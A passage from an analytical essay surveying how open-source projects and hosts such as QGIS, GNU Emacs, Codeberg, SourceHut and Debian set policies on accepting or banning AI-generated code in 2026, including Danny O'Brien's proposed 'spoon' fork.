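A developer on the other side firmly supported the preference but thought the policy left out nearly everything worrying about LLMs, such as the erosion of taste and motivation. Some people refuse to use LLMs for political reasons, such as concern for the environment. Others can't afford the best models, can't use them well, or get no joy from them. If GHC treated all code alike, the developer argued, these people would fall behind colleagues who produce far more with AI, and a "neutral" policy would really favour output above everything else.

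Fairness is a reason both to allow AI and to restrict it. An LLM may help someone with an injury contribute to a project, but it may also shut out someone who can't pay for a subscription if reviewers come to expect an AI user's pace. Stating a preference for work done without AI does little for the second person, since the faster patches keep arriving. LLVM's reserved issues protect people who work without AI more directly, without implying that anyone else's work is second-rate.

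The objector's argument about the environment was stronger. When asked to show some empathy for people worried about global warming and drinking water, the objector agreed that the worries were valid but didn't see how a preference for human-written code would help while people could still use LLMs for research. The objector said anyone who wanted fewer data centres would have to lobby politicians. Much the same argument applies to DeVault's fork of Vim.

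### QGIS: from conditions towards a ban

QGIS, an open-source program for making and analysing maps, began with conditions much like LLVM's. It required a human in the loop, and its pull-request form had a checkbox for disclosing AI use. By spring 2026 some of its developers no longer thought this was enough.

On 31 March, in *Floating an idea*, Dawson (2026) suggested blocking all AI-based contributions except those from core developers. He based this on his own tests of tools including Claude and Gemini, which still produced many hallucinations and a lot of convoluted, unstable code, rather than on social or environmental concerns. Experienced developers are more likely to catch such mistakes, which would explain his exception. Similarly, several people in LLVM's discussion had wanted to discourage only newcomers from using AI.

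His colleagues were at least as concerned about reviewers' time. In *Floating an idea*, Natsis (2026) supported a no-AI policy because QGIS was already struggling with a queue of about 100 pull requests. Another reviewer in the same discussion had spent perhaps an hour on a single LLM-generated change to the build system, where small details matter a lot. The reviewer called AI-assisted first contributions "a poisoned gift", even from friendly people who mean to stay, and doubted that anyone who hadn't reviewed such code could know what it was like.

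Critics of the idea worried that extra rights for core developers would discourage newcomers, and that a stricter rule would lead contributors to hide their AI use. Natsis replied that QGIS was, if anything, so welcoming that it now attracted AI contributions. Another participant said that some contributors were already hiding their AI use, despite the checkbox and a policy that allowed it. If that is right, the lenient policy hadn't made contributors as honest about AI use as its defenders expected.

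Dawson came back in June with a milder proposal, *Tightening AI submission policy?* He wanted to combine the rules of GDAL, the mapping library, with Godot's requirement that people contribute only what they understand. GDAL makes the human author responsible for every line. It also discourages the verbosity typical of LLMs, and its maintainers may close verbose contributions, assuming that unlabelled ones came from an LLM. This would also affect some people who write at length without an LLM. Godot announced its ban a week after Dawson's message, having decided that its own requirement wasn't enough.

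In autumn 2026, QGIS's developers had a proposal to consider that would replace their existing policy with a strict ban. It is unclear whether they have adopted it. The complaints from the spring probably explain much of the proposal, because a reviewer would still lose the hour spent on the build system even if contributors improved their disclosure and promised to understand the code.

Rust's rule would have required the contributor to find a willing reviewer first, and if nobody had volunteered, nobody would have spent the hour. In the spring, QGIS's developers had discussed a related idea, a "Funded review" label for pull requests with a designated, paid reviewer. Either approach could spare the volunteers who don't want this work, but only when contributors admit that they used AI.

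## Emacs, Gram and SourceHut: how far the refusal has spread

The text editor Emacs refuses AI-generated code for now. It belongs to the GNU Project, which develops a free-software operating system. In March 2026 the Emacs maintainers were rejecting such code "as a precaution" while they waited for GNU to set one policy for all its packages. More than 100 people have since signed Human Emacs (2026), a pledge to keep a version of Emacs free of AI-generated code whatever GNU decides.

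### Waiting for GNU

GNU's main worry is copyright. People who make larger changes to Emacs sign their copyright over to the Free Software Foundation, the charity that supports GNU, so that it can enforce the GPL. If nobody owns what an LLM wrote, the contributor has nothing to sign over. The Emacs user Andros Fenollosa, replying to a reader of *Human fear in Emacs* on andros.dev, says that GNU has always accepted public-domain code without paperwork. That is a good answer for one patch, but it gets weaker as more code falls outside the GPL's protection.

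In April the FSF was working on a policy, according to a message on the GCC mailing list (2026). Emacs users widely discussed its caution in late June and seemed mostly to support it, as the weekly round-up *2026-06-29 Emacs news* (2026) noted. Ottenheimer (2026) wrote in *GNU Maintainer* that in early November the maintainers were still rejecting code whose author admitted using an LLM, pending advice from the FSF's lawyers. GNU doesn't appear to have announced a decision since.

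Two other GNU packages have adopted bans without waiting for GNU's decision. GNU Binutils, a set of tools for assembling and linking programs, refuses LLM-generated patches unless they are trivial, including patches to tests and documentation. GCC, GNU's compiler, adopted a similar ban in the summer but lets its maintainers accept LLM-written tests. Its steering committee will review the ban at the start of 2027 and expects GNU's decision to influence it, according to It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly*.

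The signatories of Human Emacs welcome the temporary refusal but don't trust the reason for it. The maintainers have talked almost only about copyright, so they might have no objection left if a lawyer found a safe way to accept LLM output. The signatories object to the harm they think LLMs do to users and communities. They decline to debate whether LLMs work well or whether downloadable models are any better. They also won't discuss contributors who lie about their patches, because that was always possible and the signatories would treat an LLM-generated patch like any other plagiarism.

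In mid-November the fork had been promised but not started. If the signatories start it, they will have an easier time than the Vim forks, which had to go back to old versions. Emacs has rejected LLM-generated code since at least March, so a fork could start from the newest version on the day GNU changed the rule, though that version might contain some undisclosed LLM code.

An argument on the Emacs development list in November made a fork look more likely. Brian Cully asked whether Emacs should knowingly accept code written by slaves if the code was correct and the copyright papers were in order. Eli Zaretskii, the lead maintainer, answered that it must, because any other answer would begin to split the community over politics unrelated to software freedom. He later added that he doesn't tolerate slavery but doesn't ask contributors how they feel about it. Ottenheimer, who finds this reprehensible,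 correctly points out that Cully had asked how the code was made, not what contributors thought. Zaretskii's answer matters for LLMs because it concerns how code is made. If the FSF's lawyers raise no objection, he seems unlikely to refuse LLM-generated code on ethical grounds.

Fenollosa, by contrast, thinks Emacs is too strict. In the summer, a contributor offered a 92-line patch to make Emacs faster and disclosed that a downloadable model had drafted it. The developers rejected it, even though the contributor had reviewed, changed and tested the code and accepted legal responsibility for it. Fenollosa would accept such patches after a stricter review, with a signed declaration much like QEMU's. Contributors would then have less reason to hide their use of AI, though this policy wouldn't satisfy anyone who signed the pledge.

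### Gram: an editor without AI features

Gram is a fork of Zed, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. LWN's *Gram 1.0 released* (2026) reported at the start of March that Gram's developer had removed the assistant, telemetry (usage data a program sends to its makers) and the collaboration features. Users still don't know whether an LLM wrote parts of the editor itself.

Whether a program has AI features doesn't determine whether its developers accept AI-generated code. Meilisearch is a search engine advertised for its AI-powered search, but its developers reject anything from outside contributors that generative AI produced. LibreOffice, an office suite, has no AI features built in, but its developers accept AI-assisted code if the contributor gets permission first.

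It is unclear what rule Gram applies to its own contributors. The announcements of versions 1.0 and 3.3.0 (the latter from 26 August) don't include one. According to *Gram 3.3.0* (dataman, 2026), the project's main idea is that writing code carefully by hand is right and good, so an LLM-written patch would probably be unwelcome. The question may hardly have come up so far, because a joke on Gram's page describes its community as one grumpy toad.

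The code that Gram inherited is a bigger uncertainty. Its developer started from a recent version of Zed and removed features, but not commits that an LLM may have helped write. Zed's makers build AI coding tools, and it would be surprising if they had never used them on Zed. Someone on a Russian forum asked why Gram needed to exist, since Zed users can turn off the AI and telemetry in the settings. Those settings disable features, but they don't remove any code that an LLM wrote.

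### Codeberg and SourceHut

A hosting site can refuse AI-generated code for thousands of projects at once, and Codeberg, the German non-profit that hosts EVi and Gram, was the first to do so. On 22 July 2026 its members voted by 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to stop hosting projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools. About half of the active members took part. OMG! Ubuntu's *Codeberg bans AI generated code* (2026) reports that Codeberg gave its costs as a reason, including the price of storage drives, which had risen from about €700 to €3,700 each. The programmer Armin Ronacher objects in *Codeberg Divides* that he couldn't say what share of his recent projects an LLM had written. He thinks a harsher rule would probably be better than a vague one.

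SourceHut, which DeVault founded and which hosts Vim Classic and the Human Emacs mailing list, took a harsher line on 27 August. After a discussion with users, its staff decided to prohibit "original content written with or which facilitates the use of LLMs" or other generative AI. The rule covers code, artwork, bug reports and emails, and took effect for new projects on 10 September, after the usual two weeks' notice. It sets no minimum share of AI-generated content, so Ronacher's difficulty with percentages doesn't arise.

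| Case | Under SourceHut's rule |
|---|---|
| A copy of the Linux kernel, or one contributor's working version of it | Allowed |
| The main home of the Linux kernel | Not suitable, because the kernel accepts AI-assisted code |
| A handwritten program that its author had an LLM check for security flaws | Allowed, though SourceHut discourages it |
| A handwritten plugin that connects an editor to an LLM | Not welcome |
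| An older project that used an LLM and has stopped | Allowed |
| An older project that intends to continue using one | Has to move |

SourceHut's staff look at each case separately and are willing to make exceptions. They chose the word "original" so that people could still keep copies of large projects that have looser rules. Someone who works on one Linux driver can prepare her patches on SourceHut without being held responsible for the rest of the kernel. But a programmer who has an LLM translate her bug report into English would need an exception, because the LLM helped produce the report.

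SourceHut gives practical reasons for the change. It says AI-generated projects tend to have larger codebases, very frequent commits and elaborate automatic tests that waste computing time, and that their authors often abandon them. Its staff gave no figures, so it's hard to tell how much the rule will save. They also complain that programs collecting code from the site to train LLMs have caused outages. But those programs will keep coming regardless of what SourceHut hosts, so the rule won't reduce the outages.

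The staff admit that politics and ethics mattered more to them. They accept that LLMs find real bugs and that many programmers get good results from them. But they object to the electricity LLMs use, their effect on jobs, and companies that train on open-source code without respecting its licences, much as DeVault had when he forked Vim. They also think hosting is a better place to act than private life, because a company's policies can have more effect than one person taking shorter showers. That argument is stronger for a host than for a fork of a text editor, though a project that leaves SourceHut can use just as much AI elsewhere.

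People who want to keep using AI have to leave SourceHut, but there is no fixed deadline. They should make a plan as soon as they can, and SourceHut offers help to anyone who needs more time. They can run SourceHut's open-source software themselves or move to a site that uses Forgejo, a similar program that is easier to set up. The staff also suggest GitHub. A tool called hut exports most of a project's data, and another copy of SourceHut can import nearly all of it.

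SourceHut won't use software to detect AI-generated code or go looking for hidden use. It trusts users to be honest about it, as it already does when they say they can't afford to pay. If staff find out that someone lied, they suspend the account. They also promise to act against users who harass people for having used AI.

### Twenty-two bans

On 11 November 2026 the catalogue Open Source Says No listed 22 projects that ban AI-generated contributions. Anyone can suggest a project by pasting a link to its GitHub repository, which opens a prefilled request. The project's policy is then checked automatically. Each entry includes a quote from the policy, what it covers and the date it was last verified, which in most cases was within the previous month.

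The list's count of twenty-two bans in open source is certainly too low. It omits SDL and Godot, which both have well-known bans. The suggestion form accepts only GitHub links, which makes it easier to miss projects hosted elsewhere, although Zig is listed with a Codeberg address. A project also needs a written rule and somebody to suggest it, so the list leaves out maintainers who quietly close every AI-generated pull request without a written ban.

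The entries also vary widely. They include QEMU, a small PHP library, a programming course, and a collection of add-ons for Claude whose maintainer got too many pull requests. A listed project may still contain AI-generated code. Immich, a popular photo storage program, asks outsiders not to open pull requests generated with an LLM, and Meilisearch's rule covers only outside contributions, so both projects' own developers may use AI tools.

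Entries also go out of date quickly. QEMU dropped its full ban within a month. Libreboot, which replaces the software that starts a computer, dropped its total ban in November and adopted a policy of reducing AI-generated code, with exceptions, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026).

No better count seems to exist, but a vote at Debian in August gives a better idea of opinion because it asked the developers of one large project to rank eight policies. In the tally from Debian (2026), 273 voters preferred accepting AI-assisted work under conditions to a complete ban, and 111 preferred the ban. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* reports that the winning option only encourages disclosure.

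Among the catalogue's larger entries, stb, a collection of small public-domain libraries that many games use, has the strictest rule. Its author, Sean Barrett, who suggested the words "must not" to SDL, refuses AI-generated code and documentation, and also "code or bug reports which has been reviewed or analyzed by AI". He wouldn't accept a five-line fix that a programmer wrote by hand if her employer's system had automatically run it through an LLM for review, though SDL's April rule would allow it.

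Barrett's rule on bug reports could do more harm. If an LLM finds a way to crash a game with a damaged image and a person confirms it, the rule still bars them from reporting it to stb. An attacker can use the same LLM to find the bug. The rule spares Barrett a lot of bad reports, but it also blocks valid ones, leaving players at risk from bugs he never hears about.

### O'Brien's spoon

Danny O'Brien, a writer and long-time free-software advocate, thinks most of these projects are going in the wrong direction. He explains why in two essays from that November, both in the *Archive for the ‘AI’ Category* (2026) of his blog, Oblomovka. In the first, he compares the bans to a cordon sanitaire, a barrier around an infected area. He argues that a cordon works when it encloses something small, but free software is itself the small area and is shutting itself off from everyone else. He would rather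 its developers learned to use LLMs and built free ones. To deal with the flood of bad patches, he would have AIs read them and correct the agents that sent them.

The second essay, O'Brien's *Forks and Spoons* (2026), is more practical. O'Brien values forks because they let people who disagree go separate ways. He recalls that XEmacs, a rival version of Emacs from 1992, lasted two decades before its users drifted back, and that a 1997 fork of GCC did so well that it became the official GCC. But he thinks a split over AI is lopsided, because developers who use AI can copy anything from the fork that refuses it, while that fork can take nothing back. The developers who use AI can also write code and fix flaws faster, at least at first.

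He therefore proposes a friendlier kind of fork, which he calls a spoon. The developers who like AI would run their own branch and invite all AI-generated contributions to it, sparing the colleagues who don't want them. They would also run the servers that absorb the traffic from data collectors. They would pass what they learned back to the other branch as written specifications, from which people could write their own code. He would like to try this at Guix, GNU's package manager, whose community dislikes AI but failed to agree on a proposal to restrict it.

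Specifications could work. A Vim Classic contributor can already write her own fix from Vim's public warnings without looking at the patch, and SourceHut lets people ask an LLM questions and then write the code themselves. Barrett's rule and Gordon's September text would both exclude a specification that came from an LLM's analysis, so the idea suits moderate refusers best.

The spoon seems less likely to attract the flood of AI-generated patches. Strangers with coding agents send patches to the project they have heard of, and they are as unlikely to read a notice about a second branch as they were to read the ban, so somebody would have to redirect each patch. Volunteers on the AI-friendly branch would also get the least pleasant work, and O'Brien, who was busy with two other projects, was still looking for anyone to join him.

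There is already a little cooperation between the two sides. O'Brien helped find funding for the Spritely Institute, a free-software group whose leader, Christine Lemmer-Webber, has signed the Human Emacs pledge. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *LLM-Backed Generative AI Recommendations Published By SFC* advises even projects with zero tolerance for AI-generated code to thank a person who sends it and gently explain the refusal, as they would with a clumsy first patch. EVi, by contrast, imposes a permanent ban without appeal.

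### The code underneath

A user who installs Vim Classic on Linux to avoid AI-generated code still relies on the kernel to read each file she opens from the disk, and the kernel project accepts AI-assisted code. She could choose an older kernel that still gets security fixes, but its maintainers take those fixes from newer versions, so she would have the same problem as with an old Vim.

The compiler is a less obvious case. Even if an LLM wrote part of it, the editor's own source is still human work. But a compiler adds its own short routines to many programs, for example to do arithmetic the processor can't do directly. If an LLM wrote one of those routines, a copy ends up inside the editor.

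She could insist on GCC because of its ban. But GCC's *AI Policy* exempts code imported from other projects, such as libsanitizer, a library that helps programmers catch memory errors. GCC gets it from LLVM, which accepts AI-assisted code. Programmers would normally use libsanitizer only while testing, so little of it should reach her editor. Still, AI-assisted code can enter GCC through the library, and GCC could prevent this only by maintaining its own version.

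Switching to another operating system doesn't let her avoid projects that accept LLM-written code either. Redox OS, which is in the catalogue of bans, refuses LLM-generated contributions, but its developers write it mostly in Rust, whose compiler project accepts LLM-written code under conditions and depends on LLVM. Among Linux distributions, Gentoo's ban doesn't cover the programs Gentoo packages, and the ban that Debian's developers rejected, set out in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), would also have exempted upstream projects that use LLMs.

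LibreOffice's developers say openly that they can't avoid the influence of AI tools. Saunders (2026), in *Updated (and more restrictive) policy for LLM usage in LibreOffice development*, explains that the libraries and compilers they depend on already include AI-assisted code, and that ignoring security reports because an LLM helped with them would hurt users. But the same announcement tightens the project's rules. Contributors must now be able to explain every changed line in their own words, and LLMs are barred from some parts of the code.

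That is consistent. LibreOffice's reviewers don't review kernel patches, so AI-generated code in the kernel takes none of their time, and a newcomer can still learn LibreOffice with a compiler that an LLM helped to write. Someone boycotting the AI industry has more of a problem, because she relies on its products every time she turns on her computer, though she can still decline to add to them.

She can take some encouragement from GNU's history. Sicpers.info's *Free Software and LLM Contribution Policies*, which argues against the bans, recalls that the first GNU programs ran on proprietary Unix systems. GNU's developers replaced the proprietary parts one at a time, and they could tell from the licences which parts were left. Someone replacing AI-generated code in the same way would have to rely on the labels in the commit log, and new code would be added to the software she depends on faster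 than she could rewrite it.
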